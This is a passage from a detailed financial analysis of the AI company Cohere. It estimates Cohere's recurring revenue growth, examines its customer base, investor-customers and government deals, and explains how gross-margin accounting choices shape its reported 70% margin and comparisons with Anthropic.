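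The level has to come from arithmetic, then. Growth of 165% means multiplying by 2.65, and the best guide to where Cohere stood in September 2025 is the $150 million that Gomez gave three weeks later:

$150 million × 2.65 ≈ $400 million

The true starting level could have been a bit lower if Cohere only reached $150 million in October, or higher if Gomez's figure was out of date. Either would change the result.

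| ARR at the end of September 2025 | Implied ARR a year later | Growth per quarter since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $143 million (curve between reported levels) | $379 million | 16% |
| $150 million (Gomez's October figure) | $398 million | 18% |
| $160 million (steady 50% path) | $424 million | 21% |

Each of these figures is a minimum because the growth rate is given as "more than" 165%. The true figures are probably not much higher, since a company that had grown by 175% would have said so. The calculations also assume that Cohere measured ARR the same way at both dates. If it had broadened its definition and recalculated the earlier level to match, the dollar figures would be higher than these.

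On any of the three, Cohere's growth has slowed a great deal. Three more quarters at 50% would have taken it from $240 million to $810 million, about twice what it seems to have reached. Growth of 18% a quarter is far below the rate in the memo, but it would still roughly double the company in a year. That is faster than most software businesses grow, and it can fairly be called "rapid".

Cohere's choice of comparison hides some of the slowdown. The year ending in September 2026 includes the last quarter of 2025, when the company added about $90 million, more than a third of the growth over the twelve months. In the nine months after December, ARR rose by about 66%, or around $50 million a quarter. This is roughly half of what Cohere added in the last quarter of 2025, but well above the $30 million or so it added in each earlier quarter.

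The same numbers also allow a less gloomy reading. Cohere grew from $100 million in the middle of May 2025 to about $400 million at the end of September 2026, an average of about 28% a quarter, which is very close to its pace in the summer of 2025. The fourth quarter of 2025 then looks like a temporary jump in fairly steady growth. Customers who might have signed in early 2026 may have signed in December instead, or Cohere may have counted contracts some months before they went live. An analyst who wants one growth rate for Cohere would do better to use 28% than the memo's 50%, because it covers more than a year and doesn't depend on the $240 million.

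In September 2026, Cohere's annual recurring revenue was about $400 million, still some 10% below the level its 2023 pitch deck had forecast for December 2024. If it kept growing at 18% a quarter, it would end 2026 at around $470 million, passing the old forecast about two years late.

Part of the growth in 2026 might have come from a merger. In April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, announced plans to merge, as SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) reports. If the merger took effect before the end of September and Cohere added Aleph Alpha's contracts to its own, the 165% overstates how fast the original business grew. Each $10 million of acquired ARR would account for nearly seven percentage points of the yearly growth and about one point of the quarterly rate since December. Sacra attributes the growth to new customers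 and to existing ones buying more after the launch of North, and doesn't mention acquired revenue. François Chadwick, the finance chief, likewise said that customers came for security and for models that are cheap to run, according to 杨. Both explanations suggest that most of the growth was Cohere's own, but neither separates it from any acquired revenue.

The same question will come up with AISLE, a security company that Cohere has signed a letter of intent to acquire. Any AISLE contracts would count toward Cohere's ARR only after the deal was complete. A buyer of Cohere's shares should ask for a growth rate that excludes both companies.

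## Who pays Cohere, and how dependable the revenue is

Cohere names some of its customers but doesn't publish what they pay. When it raised money in August 2025, Cohere said it was working with Oracle, Dell, the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Bell Canada, Fujitsu, LG CNS (the IT arm of the Korean group LG), the German software company SAP, and Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for American hospitals. Dina reports that by October 2026 Cohere was also naming TD Bank, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine maker TKMS. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) also lists the Formula One team Aston Martin Aramco.

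### What the known customers buy

| Customer | Reported business with Cohere |
|---|---|
| RBC | Multi-year contract; tested North and now uses it |
| Bell Canada | Uses North internally; sells Cohere's technology to clients from its own data centres |
| Fujitsu | Multi-year contract; works with Cohere on models for Japanese companies |
| LG | Multi-year contract; partner in Korea |
| Oracle | Multi-year contract; offers Cohere's models to its own clients |
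| Dell | Early user of North; offers it to clients for their own premises |
| SAP | Builds Cohere's models into its business software |
| Ensemble Health Partners | AI agents for hospital administration |
| CoreWeave | North, for customer support |
| TD Bank, PwC, TKMS | No details public |

Four of the companies in the table (Bell, Oracle, Dell and SAP) pass Cohere's products on to their own clients. A reseller needs the products only as long as its clients keep asking for them, whereas a bank that runs North for its own staff needs it every working day. A reseller may have promised Cohere a minimum payment, which would make the income steadier, but no such terms are public.

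RBC looks like the best example of a direct user. It tested North before the launch, along with Dell, Ensemble and Bell, according to Upstarts Media. PYMNTS's *Startup Cohere Raises $500 Million for Its AI Model for Enterprises* lists it as a client using the product in August 2025. Asplund also calls RBC a design partner, which means a large company that Cohere works with closely to train a model for its industry. Cohere trains the model on artificial data suited to that industry, so it can sell the model to the company's competitors without using anyone's private data. Fujitsu has the same role for Japanese businesses. Such a customer may be worth more to Cohere than its fees, and it may also have negotiated a discount for helping.

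### CoreWeave's support desk

In February 2026, Cohere described one deployment in some detail. It said that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, had connected North to its customer support system in 90 days. 凤凰网's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), a Chinese article on Cohere's latest funding round, summarises this story, which is a seller's account of a success.

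When a CoreWeave client reports a problem, North collects the details, searches the technical documents and helps pass the case to an engineer. The average time to resolve a problem fell from 4–8 days to 2–5 days, a drop of about 40% between the midpoints. Much of the saving could plausibly come from the early steps, because an engineer who receives a complete case doesn't have to write back and wait for an answer.

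CoreWeave changed its internal processes at the same time, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without North. The two ranges overlap, and it is odd to give an average as a range, though perhaps each covers several kinds of problem. The summary doesn't include a price, contract length or number of cases.

The lower estimate of Cohere's 2025 revenue, about $85 million, assumed that new customers took three months to go live. CoreWeave, a technology company with plenty of engineers, took about 90 days, so a bank could easily take longer.

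Quick installation could also make it easier for customers to leave. If CoreWeave could connect North in 90 days, it could perhaps connect a competitor's product just as quickly. In October 2026, Cohere released North 2 with shared stores of knowledge and a memory that carries over between sessions. Customers who build these up will have more to lose by leaving.

### Contract length and renewal

Investors can judge how dependable revenue is by how long the contracts last, whether customers renew and buy more, how much of the revenue comes from a few customers, and whether the customers are independent of the seller. Cohere does best on contract length. Sacra says that Oracle, Fujitsu, RBC, LG and the software company Notion have signed multi-year contracts, but not how many years they run, when they end or whether the customers can leave early.

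Cohere also sells pay-as-you-go access to its models, which doesn't commit developers to any future spending. This part of the business can't be very large. If about 85% of revenue comes from private deployments, everything else amounts to roughly $36 million of the $240 million, and some of that must be under contract too.

The usual measure of renewal and expansion is net revenue retention:

Net revenue retention = current ARR from the customers of a year ago ÷ their ARR a year ago

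If last year's customers paid $100 million then and pay $110 million now, net revenue retention is 110%, even if a few of them have left. The measure excludes revenue from new customers. Sacra attributes Cohere's growth in 2026 to both new and existing customers, but there is no public figure for either group's contribution.

Even a published renewal rate would have been of limited use for 2025. Cohere began that year with ARR of $50 million to $62 million, so around three-quarters or more of the $240 million was less than a year old at year-end. Customers who signed multi-year contracts in 2025 won't have to decide whether to renew until 2027 at the earliest. The customers who could have left in 2025 were mostly those who bought before Cohere turned to private deployments, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to what newer customers will do.

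### Did Cohere really have only 15 customers?

In October 2026 Cohere said it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That implies it had 15 customers in October 2025, when its ARR was $150 million, an average of $10 million per customer. In September 2026 its ARR was about $400 million, which averages about $1.3 million across the 300 customers.

Cohere very likely had more than 15 paying customers in 2025. It had already named eight companies it worked with in August of that year, and it has sold access to its models publicly since 2022. The count of 15 must at least leave out developers on pay-as-you-go plans.

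The most likely explanation is that "customers" means buyers of North, but the coverage doesn't confirm this. North went on general sale in August 2025, so 15 buyers two months later would be a normal start, and a 20-fold rise in the following year would be impressive but plausible. Trinh describes the 300 as Cohere's "client base", and Dina describes them as its customer count. Cohere might instead count only organisations that spend above some minimum. It might also have started counting the clients it reaches through Bell or Oracle, not just the partners themselves, in which case some of the increase reflects only a change of method.

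Aleph Alpha's customers probably don't explain Cohere's 165% growth in ARR to the end of September. Cohere and the German company signed their merger agreement that month, in 2026, but 凤凰网 reported on 30 October that the deal had not closed. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) described it as in its final steps.

Taken literally, the figures mean that the average customer's spending fell by 87% in a year, which would suggest that Cohere had run out of large buyers and was signing up small ones, or counting pilots. If Cohere instead had 150 customers of all kinds in October 2025, the average was $1 million, and losing one typical customer would have cost it less than 1% of its ARR rather than nearly 7%. If the 300 customers are also only North buyers, the $1.3 million average is too high, since some of the ARR comes from customers who buy only the models.

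Even if the count is taken literally, it could fit very different businesses. In the table below, 15 original customers paid $150 million in 2025, and total ARR a year later is $400 million. The retention rates are invented.

| Net revenue retention | Original 15 customers now pay | Other 285 customers pay | Average for the other 285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $120 million | $280 million | $0.98 million |
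| 100% | $150 million | $250 million | $0.88 million |
| 150% | $225 million | $175 million | $0.61 million |

In the top row, Cohere is losing business from its oldest customers and replacing it quickly. In the bottom row, more than half of its income depends on 15 organisations, which are buying much more each year. The public figures are consistent with both scenarios, which an investor would value differently.

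In any case, an average can't show how much revenue comes from a few large customers. If Cohere's ten largest customers paid $20 million each, they would provide half of the $400 million, however many customers made up the rest. Accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, but Cohere is private and has published no such information. A buyer of its shares should ask for the share of ARR from the ten largest customers, and for the number of customers paying over $100,000 and over $1 million at both dates. The $10 million average is best ignored until Cohere defines "customer".

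### Customers who are also investors

Several of Cohere's customers and partners own part of it.

| Organisation | Investment | Business with Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | June 2023 | Customer; offers Cohere's models to clients |
| SAP | July 2023 | Builds Cohere's models into its software |
| Fujitsu | 2024 | Customer and partner in Japan |
| AMD | By August 2025 | Uses North; supplies chips |
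| Schwarz Group | Committed in April 2026 | Plans to offer Cohere's models on its cloud |
| Bell | October 2026 | Uses North and sells Cohere's technology |

Cohere (2023) named Oracle as an investor in that year's funding round, and SAP announced its own investment a month later. The evidence for Fujitsu's stake is weaker, coming from Komo, a site that compiles company information. AMD's staff use North for internal and engineering work, according to the business news site Pulse 2.0. The table may well leave out other investors that are also customers, because Trinh cites the data company CB Insights as counting more than 60 investors in Cohere.

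Some links are less direct. CoreWeave buys North, but it also rents computing power to Cohere, and in April 2025 it named Cohere among the first users of its newest Nvidia systems. If the two companies negotiated both deals together, the price of one might partly reflect the other. Aston Martin Aramco's sponsor, the Saudi oil company Aramco, has invested in Cohere through its venture capital arm, Prosperity7.

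On the favourable reading, these are strategic buyers who know the product. Bell, the best example, agreed to use and sell Cohere's technology in July 2025. Its venture arm invested 15 months later, after Bell had seen whether its staff and clients wanted the technology. Schwarz, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, also has a business reason. It runs a cloud service, STACKIT, and wants to offer European organisations AI under European control, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine* explains. Such owners are also less likely than other customers to leave for a slightly cheaper competitor.

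The unfavourable reading is that some of the demand depends on the investment. An investor that buys from Cohere can help to raise the value of its own shares, so a purchase might make sense even when the software isn't worth its price. Schwarz had committed $600 million to Cohere. If it spent a tenth of that sum each year on Cohere's products, the $60 million would be about 15% of Cohere's ARR. No such payment has been reported, but the example shows that an investor could make a difference to ARR by spending a small fraction of its investment. Revenue from investors is also poor evidence of whether companies with no stake in Cohere would buy.

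This worry applies only partly to the memo, because Schwarz and Bell Ventures invested in 2026 and their stakes can't explain the $240 million of ARR at the end of 2025. Oracle, SAP, Fujitsu and AMD were already shareholders by then, and how much of the ARR came from them is unknown. The worry is greater for revenue from late 2026 onwards, particularly from Schwarz, which invested before deploying the models on its cloud. Cohere didn't name RBC, TD Bank, PwC or TKMS as investors when it announced its June 2023, August 2025 and October 2026 funding rounds, so renewals by these four would be the most convincing evidence of ordinary demand.

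Audited accounts would show only part of Cohere's revenue from its shareholders. Companies have to disclose transactions with "related parties", but among shareholders the term generally covers only those with control or significant influence. Accountants usually presume significant influence at 20% of the votes, so a customer with a 2% stake would normally not count. An investor should ask Cohere how much of its ARR comes from shareholders of any size, and whether they pay the same prices as other customers.

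### Governments as customers

Cohere says it supplies sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run under its own control and law. Governments have shown a lot of interest, but evidence of purchases is much harder to find. In June 2026 Cohere signed a memorandum of understanding with Québec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology, its first with a provincial government. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*, reports that it covers workshops and discussions, has no financial implications and is not a contract. She thinks the province may be working out what it needs before it starts buying. The memorandum could lead to revenue later, but it adds nothing to ARR now.

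Much larger sums have come from Canada's federal government, though not as payment for software. Asplund lists $240 million from a federal programme to expand computing capacity. The government announced that sum in Canadian dollars, and its resemblance to Cohere's ARR is a coincidence. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada was one of two investors that put in $100 million in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The government then agreed to buy shares worth up to C$1.6 billion. In return, Cohere has promised jobs, computing infrastructure and a Canadian headquarters, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), which mentions no government purchase of Cohere's products.

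None of these announcements gives the value of a government contract for Cohere's software. An analyst could search the Canadian government's public register of contracts, which generally covers those above C$10,000, but a department's purchase of Cohere's models through Bell would probably appear there as a contract with Bell.

The federal stake also makes Ottawa a less independent buyer. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in the release that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". A department might choose Cohere on merit, as the best way to keep sensitive data in Canada, or because the government wants its investment to do well. A contract won in open competition would be better evidence of demand than one awarded directly, and purchases by governments with no stake in Cohere would be stronger evidence than either.

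### The shift away from the United States

Cohere depends much less on American customers than it did. BetaKit reports that at the Bloomberg conference in October 2025, Gomez said the United States had provided 80% of revenue the year before and that most revenue now came from other countries. Asplund gives a smaller drop in the American share, from about 85% to about 55% in under a year. The accounts differ on whether that share had fallen below half, but applying each to the reported revenue levels gives similar results.

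| Basis | Period | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez | End of 2024 ($50 million, 80% American) | $40 million | $10 million |
| Gomez | October 2025 ($150 million, at most half American) | At most $75 million | At least $75 million |
| Asplund | End of 2024 ($62 million, 85% American) | $53 million | $9 million |
| Asplund | October 2025 ($150 million, 55% American) | $83 million | $68 million |

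These calculations are rough, because they apply shares of revenue to ARR. On either basis, though, business outside the United States grew more than sevenfold and accounted for about two-thirds of Cohere's growth. Its American business may have grown too, by nearly 60% on Asplund's figures, but its share of revenue fell because business elsewhere grew faster.

Selling in more countries makes a company's revenue safer if it has many customers there. Cohere entered Japan through Fujitsu and Korea through LG, and it sells to Canadian organisations partly through Bell, so it may have reduced its dependence on one country by depending more on a few partners. The split by country can also mislead, since revenue from a German company that uses Cohere's models through Oracle could be counted as American if Oracle pays Cohere.

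There is no public split for 2026. Cohere's plans for Europe would probably reduce the American share again. They would also make Cohere more reliant on Schwarz, because Cohere intends to deliver much of its European business through STACKIT.

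## What a 70% gross margin includes and leaves out

Cohere's gross margin of 70% depends partly on which expenses it counts as cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of delivering its products:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

The gross margin formula uses recognised revenue, so an investor can't multiply the memo's 70% by the $240 million of ARR. If Cohere's 2025 revenue was roughly $120 million, the company spent about $36 million on serving customers and had about $84 million left for everything else.

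### Which costs count

| Cost | Usual place in the accounts | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to answer customers' requests | Cost of revenue | Little, except for free trials |
| Cloud marketplace commissions | Cost of revenue or sales | A lot |
| Customer support | Cost of revenue | Some, if the same staff also sell upgrades |
| Installation engineers | Cost of revenue | A lot |
| Training runs for general models | Research | Little |
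| Research staff | Research | Some, if they also work for particular customers |
| Sales staff and advertising | Sales and marketing | Little |

The computing line covers rent for chips or, if the supplier owns them, depreciation, which spreads their purchase price over the years of use. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company's online store, the cloud company keeps part of the price as a marketplace commission. The supplier can treat that commission as a cost of delivering the model or of finding the customer. Anthropic records its cloud partners' share under sales and marketing rather than cost of revenue, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

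Installation is the hardest cost to classify for a company like Cohere. An engineer who spends three months connecting North to a bank's document systems is delivering a product. But if the engineer also writes software that every later bank will use, some of that time is product development, and the company can fairly record it as research. Cohere's work with design partners such as RBC mixes the two, since it also produces models for sale to the partners' competitors.

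Suppose a supplier has revenue of 100. It spends 15 on computing for paying customers, 5 on support, 7 on installation engineers and 3 on marketplace commissions, plus 4 on computing for free trials. Each row of the table moves one more cost out of cost of revenue.

| Classification | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| All five costs in cost of revenue | 34 | 66% |
| Free trials moved to sales | 30 | 70% |
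| Installation engineers moved to research | 23 | 77% |
| Marketplace commissions moved to sales | 20 | 80% |

The supplier makes the same final profit or loss in every row. At Cohere's estimated revenue, the seven points for installation engineers would equal $8.4 million a year, enough to pay about 40 engineers $200,000 each. A company of Cohere's size could easily employ that many, so an investor can learn little from its 70% margin without knowing where the company records their pay.

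Cohere lets design partners use its encrypted hosting service for free during the beta, according to its *Model Vault Encrypted Pricing*. The service runs on Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, so providing it still costs money. Cohere could count that expense as research, because it is testing the service, or as sales, because it hopes the partners will become paying customers. The public beta began in October 2026, so it can't have affected the 2025 margin, but the same accounting question applies to North if its early users tested it without paying in 2025.

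### Why private deployment raises the percentage

Suppose a workload is worth $100 to a customer and takes $40 of computing to run. If the supplier hosts the model, it bills $100, pays $40 for computing and keeps $60, a gross margin of 60%. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, it pays the $40 itself and will pay the supplier at most $60. The supplier keeps nearly all of that, so its gross margin is close to 100%.

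Gross profit is 60 either way. Private deployment raises the gross margin by removing the computing bill from both revenue and costs. It also carries less risk for the supplier, because the customer pays for any idle chips.

For example, AWS Marketplace's *Command A (H100)* lists a Cohere software fee of $34.25 an hour for each machine, and Amazon bills the customer separately for the machine itself. One machine running all year would bring Cohere about $300,000 before any commission, with no computing cost to Cohere. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, customers similarly run Cohere's models on their own computing allowance and pay an hourly fee that compensates Cohere.

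In practice, suppliers still have to install and support their software, so their margins don't get close to 100%. GitLab is a useful benchmark because many companies run its programming tools on their own servers. GitLab (2026) reported a gross margin of 86% for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, down from 88% a year earlier. Gomez told The Information that Cohere's margins were "much closer to traditional software sales" than to those of bigger AI developers, but he didn't give a number. At 70%, Cohere's margin would still be 16 points below GitLab's.

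### What 70% overall implies for the rest of the business

When Cohere told Reuters in May 2025 that private deployments made up roughly 85% of its business, it also said that margins on them were "reaching 80%", as Wang reported. Together with the memo's 70%, this gives an estimate of the margin on everything else:

(70% − 0.85 × 80%) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 13%

By this estimate, Cohere kept only about $13 of every $100 it earned outside private deployments. Most of that revenue presumably came from developers who pay per request to use models that Cohere hosts.

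A margin this low is plausible for such a service, because the supplier pays for its chips whether or not requests arrive. If a chip costs $3 an hour and can handle $10 worth of requests in that time, the margin is 70% when the chip is always busy and 40% when it is busy half the time. The supplier breaks even at 30% use.

Still, the 13% is unreliable. It combines a share from May with a margin for the whole year, and "reaching 80%" may describe Cohere's best contracts, with the average some way below. Small errors in these inputs change the result a lot, because the calculation assigns all of the error to 15% of the business.

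| Assumption changed | Implied margin on the rest |
|---|---|
| None (85% private, 80% private margin, 70% overall) | 13% |
| Overall margin of 68% | 0% |
| Overall margin of 72% | 27% |
| Private share of 80% | 30% |
| Private share of 90% | −20% |
| Private margin of 75% | 42% |

The same arithmetic gives a range for the gross margin on private deployments. That margin was at least 70% if they were at least as profitable as the rest of the business, and at most about 82% if the rest at least broke even. Asplund estimates Cohere's gross margins at 70–80%, which is compatible with both limits, though the estimate may just combine the figures in the press.

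An 80% margin on private deployments leaves $20 of cost for every $100 of revenue. The customer pays for the hardware, so most of that $20 must go to staff and commissions. Cohere's margin therefore depends more on how it classifies installation engineers than on the price of chips.

### Zhipu's experience with the same mix

Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that is listed in Hong Kong and publishes its accounts, had almost the same revenue mix. Its prospectus showed 85% of revenue coming from on-premise deployments and 15% from its cloud service, according to NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blogger's reading of the document.

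Zhipu's gross margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025. Its on-premise margin fell from 66.0% to 48.8% because it put more staff into delivery (CnTechPost, *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending*, 2026). Most of that decline came in the second half of 2025, when the on-premise margin was 44%, down from 59% in the first half, according to Dolphin Research (2026).

Delivery staff account for most of the 15-point drop in overall margin. On-premise work still provided 74% of revenue, so the 17-point fall in its margin took about 13 points off the total. Yicai Global's *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* instead attributes the drop to the growing share of cloud business, which was less profitable, with a margin of about 19% in 2025 based on figures from S&P Global (2026).

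Zhipu's margins show how quickly an on-premise margin can fall when installations need more people. If Cohere's margin on private deployments fell by the same 17 points, its overall margin would drop from 70% to about 55%. Zhipu's margins aren't a benchmark for Cohere's, though, because Chinese customers may demand more tailoring or pay less for software.

### How many chips the models need

Cohere's models also run on relatively few chips. On its Amazon listing, Cohere says Command A runs on two chips, while competing models need as many as 32. The comparison is Cohere's own and names GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are old by December 2026 standards.

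Command A+, released in May 2026, is much larger. It has 218 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*. It uses only 25 billion of them at each step, which reduces calculation, but the chips must hold all 218 billion in memory. Storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory. The table shows the minimum hardware given by Cohere (2026) and the memory the parameters take up.

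| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | H100 chips | Newer B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 436 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 218 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 109 GB | 2 | 1 |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version needs at least six of them and would usually run on eight, because operators usually group chips in twos, fours or eights. Cohere reports negligible differences in quality between the versions and recommends the 4-bit one for most uses. With that version, a customer can run a model with 218 billion parameters on the same number of H100s as Command A.

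When Cohere hosts a model that needs fewer chips, its own costs fall. In a private deployment, the customer gets the saving at first, and Cohere benefits only if it can charge more for the software. The next table shows what happens to the workload whose computing costs 40 if a more efficient model halves that cost, or if a competitor offers the same service for 80.

| Situation | Hosted bill | Hosted margin | Self-hosted bill | Self-hosted margin | Gross profit either way |
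|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | Near 100% | 60 |
| Computing falls to 20 | 100 | 80% | 80 | Near 100% | 80 |
| Competitor charges 80 | 80 | 50% | 40 | Near 100% | 40 |

In the bottom row, Cohere loses a third of its gross profit on a self-hosted customer while its margin hardly changes. Patience (2026), in *Cohere's Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO*, warns that the largest AI companies could subsidise prices and squeeze out high-margin specialists. Private deployment would not protect Cohere from such a price war, and an investor who watched only the gross margin could miss the lost profit. Gross profit per customer, for customers with similar workloads, would be the better figure to watch.

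Cohere also limited what it can charge for Command A+ by releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run the model commercially without paying. Paying customers are presumably buying North, support, or models adapted to their needs. Support and adaptation take more staff time than a software licence, so they probably earn a lower margin.

### The 25-basis-point rise

The memo's quarter-point improvement in gross margin equals about $300,000 on revenue of $120 million. Moving one or two engineers from customer installations to research would have the same effect. GitLab also published an adjusted gross margin of 88% for the same quarter. Its two figures differ by two percentage points, eight times Cohere's reported gain.

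Press figures for 2024 suggest that Cohere's revenue was roughly $30 million that year, so it about quadrupled in 2025. With a flat margin, gross profit also quadrupled, from about $21 million to $84 million, and so did the cost of serving customers.

The margin rose surprisingly little. The shift to private deployments in 2024 should have raised the average by increasing the share of high-margin business. If private deployments had made up 60% of revenue in 2024, and each type of business had earned its estimated 2025 margin, the overall margin would have been about 53%, but the memo implies it was almost 70%.

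Perhaps private deployments already dominated in 2024, and the new strategy only matched what customers were buying. Hosted services might have been more profitable before prices for AI models fell. Or the margin on private deployments might have fallen as Cohere hired engineers to install North, cancelling the benefit of their larger share of revenue. Zhipu's results for the same year make this last explanation quite plausible, but an investor would need the margin for each line of business in both years to be sure.

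### What Model Vault could do to the margin

Model Vault is a newer service in which Cohere runs models for a customer on machines not shared with other customers. Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* describes the standard version as an environment that Cohere manages, maintains and scales. The customer gets much of the privacy of a private deployment without running the machines, and Cohere pays the computing bill that the customer would pay in a private deployment.

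Suppose the customer that spends 40 on computing switches from its own machines to Model Vault. Its payments to Cohere rise from 60 to 100, Cohere's gross profit stays at 60, and the margin drops from near 100% to 60%. If Cohere counts the whole subscription as ARR, its ARR from this customer rises by two-thirds with no increase in gross profit.

Cohere's published prices suggest that the service could be fairly profitable. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* gives $40 to $48 an hour for an instance of Command A and $57.50 for Command A+, hardware included. It doesn't specify how many chips an instance contains. If an H100 costs Cohere $3 an hour, an assumed round figure, the margin on Command A+ before support and other costs would be:

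| H100 chips per instance | Computing cost per hour | Margin at $57.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 | 90% |
| 4 | $12 | 79% |
| 8 | $24 | 58% |

Large customers will probably pay less than this. Cohere charges $25,000 a year for its smallest Embed instance, 29% less than a full year at the hourly rate. The same discount on Command A+ would reduce the margin with eight chips to a little over 40%.

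Charging by the hour should make Model Vault more profitable than charging for each request, because customers also pay for quiet periods. But customers can pause a model to save money, and some plans add capacity automatically when demand rises, so Cohere may have to keep spare chips ready. Model Vault also runs other developers' open models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. Many companies host these models, so Cohere has little to charge for beyond the hosting.

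If Model Vault mainly replaces the pay-per-request service, it could raise Cohere's overall gross margin. If it mainly replaces private deployments, or brings in new customers at margins below 70%, it will lower that margin even while gross profit grows. For example, if a company with $100 million of revenue and $70 million of gross profit adds $50 million of hosted revenue at a 50% margin, its gross margin falls to 63% but its gross profit rises by 36%, which most investors would welcome.

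Zhipu has gone much further in this direction. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) reports first-half revenue of 954 million yuan, up from about 190 million a year earlier. The analysts in S&P Global's article forecast that the cloud business will provide about 63% of revenue in 2026, at a gross margin of roughly 24%. Hosting has made Zhipu grow faster, but it earns much less gross profit per yuan of revenue than on-premise work.

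Some of Cohere's other plans could also add hardware costs. 凤凰网 reports that Cohere has promised to invest at least C$1.7 billion in Canadian computing facilities. Depreciation on any part that serves customers will count as cost of revenue. Cohere's margin on its models on Schwarz's STACKIT cloud will be high if Schwarz runs the machines and pays a licence fee, but closer to Model Vault's if Cohere rents the machines and bills the customers itself.

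The private-deployment share may become a less reliable guide to Cohere's computing costs. Cohere reported the 85% figure before it launched Model Vault, when "private" normally meant that the customer paid for the hardware. On its *Model Vault* page, Cohere markets the new service as having "the security of private hosting", and it could reasonably include the service in the private share. The share could then stay at 85% while Cohere paid a growing part of the computing bill. An investor comparing ARR in 2026 with ARR in 2025 should ask how much of each figure goes toward hardware.

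## Comparing Cohere's margins and growth with Anthropic and OpenAI

Cohere's gross margin of about 70% looked far better than its largest rivals' when CNBC reported the memo in February 2026. Press reports put Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at about 40% and OpenAI at about 33%. Much better evidence on Anthropic came on 26 October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned IPO. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call it the first "largely audited" look at the finances of a leading AI company. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results.

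### What makes a comparison fair

The figures have to cover the same period, because margins in this industry change very quickly. Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, so it spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue. The margin was about 40% in 2025 and probably above 70% by mid-2026. Cohere's 70% margin for 2025 is therefore 164 points above Anthropic's for 2024, about 30 points above its margin for 2025, and probably below its margin for mid-2026.

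The margins being compared also have to include the same costs. The data company PitchBook (2026) inferred from computing data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. A newsletter article by thesynthesisai, in *The Margin*, reported that Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue that quarter, which leaves exactly 44 cents. But the 56 cents almost certainly included training new models, because the article's first-quarter figure, 71 cents, is close to the 72 cents that Anthropic's later results imply for all computing. Cohere's 70% margin normally wouldn't include training, so much of its apparent 26-point lead would come from counting Anthropic's training costs but not Cohere's.

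Comparing one company's run rate or ARR with another's recognised revenue distorts their relative size. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but recognised only $4.6 billion of revenue during the year. Cohere ended the year with ARR of $240 million and recognised perhaps $120 million.

| Anthropic's measure | Cohere's measure | Anthropic's size relative to Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | ARR | 38 times |
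| Recognised revenue | Recognised revenue (estimate) | 38 times |
| Recognised revenue | ARR | 19 times |
| Run rate | Recognised revenue (estimate) | 75 times |

Sales through partners affect both reported revenue and margin. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, when a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the legal seller and records the full price, while Amazon collects one fee for computing and another for distribution. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that the prospectus records cloud-marketplace sales this way. For example, if a customer pays $100, of which $30 covers computing and $20 is Amazon's distribution fee, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and has $50 left after both fees.

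| Accounting treatment | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price as revenue, distribution fee under sales and marketing | $100 | $30 | 70% |
| Full price as revenue, distribution fee as a direct cost | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| Price minus distribution fee as revenue | $80 | $30 | 63% |

Anthropic uses the treatment in the top row, which gives the highest margin. Cloud marketplaces provided 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). At the invented 20% fee, counting distribution as a direct cost would lower Anthropic's overall margin by about ten points. Investors can't make this adjustment precisely because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud company, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. How Cohere treats its own marketplace commissions isn't public either.

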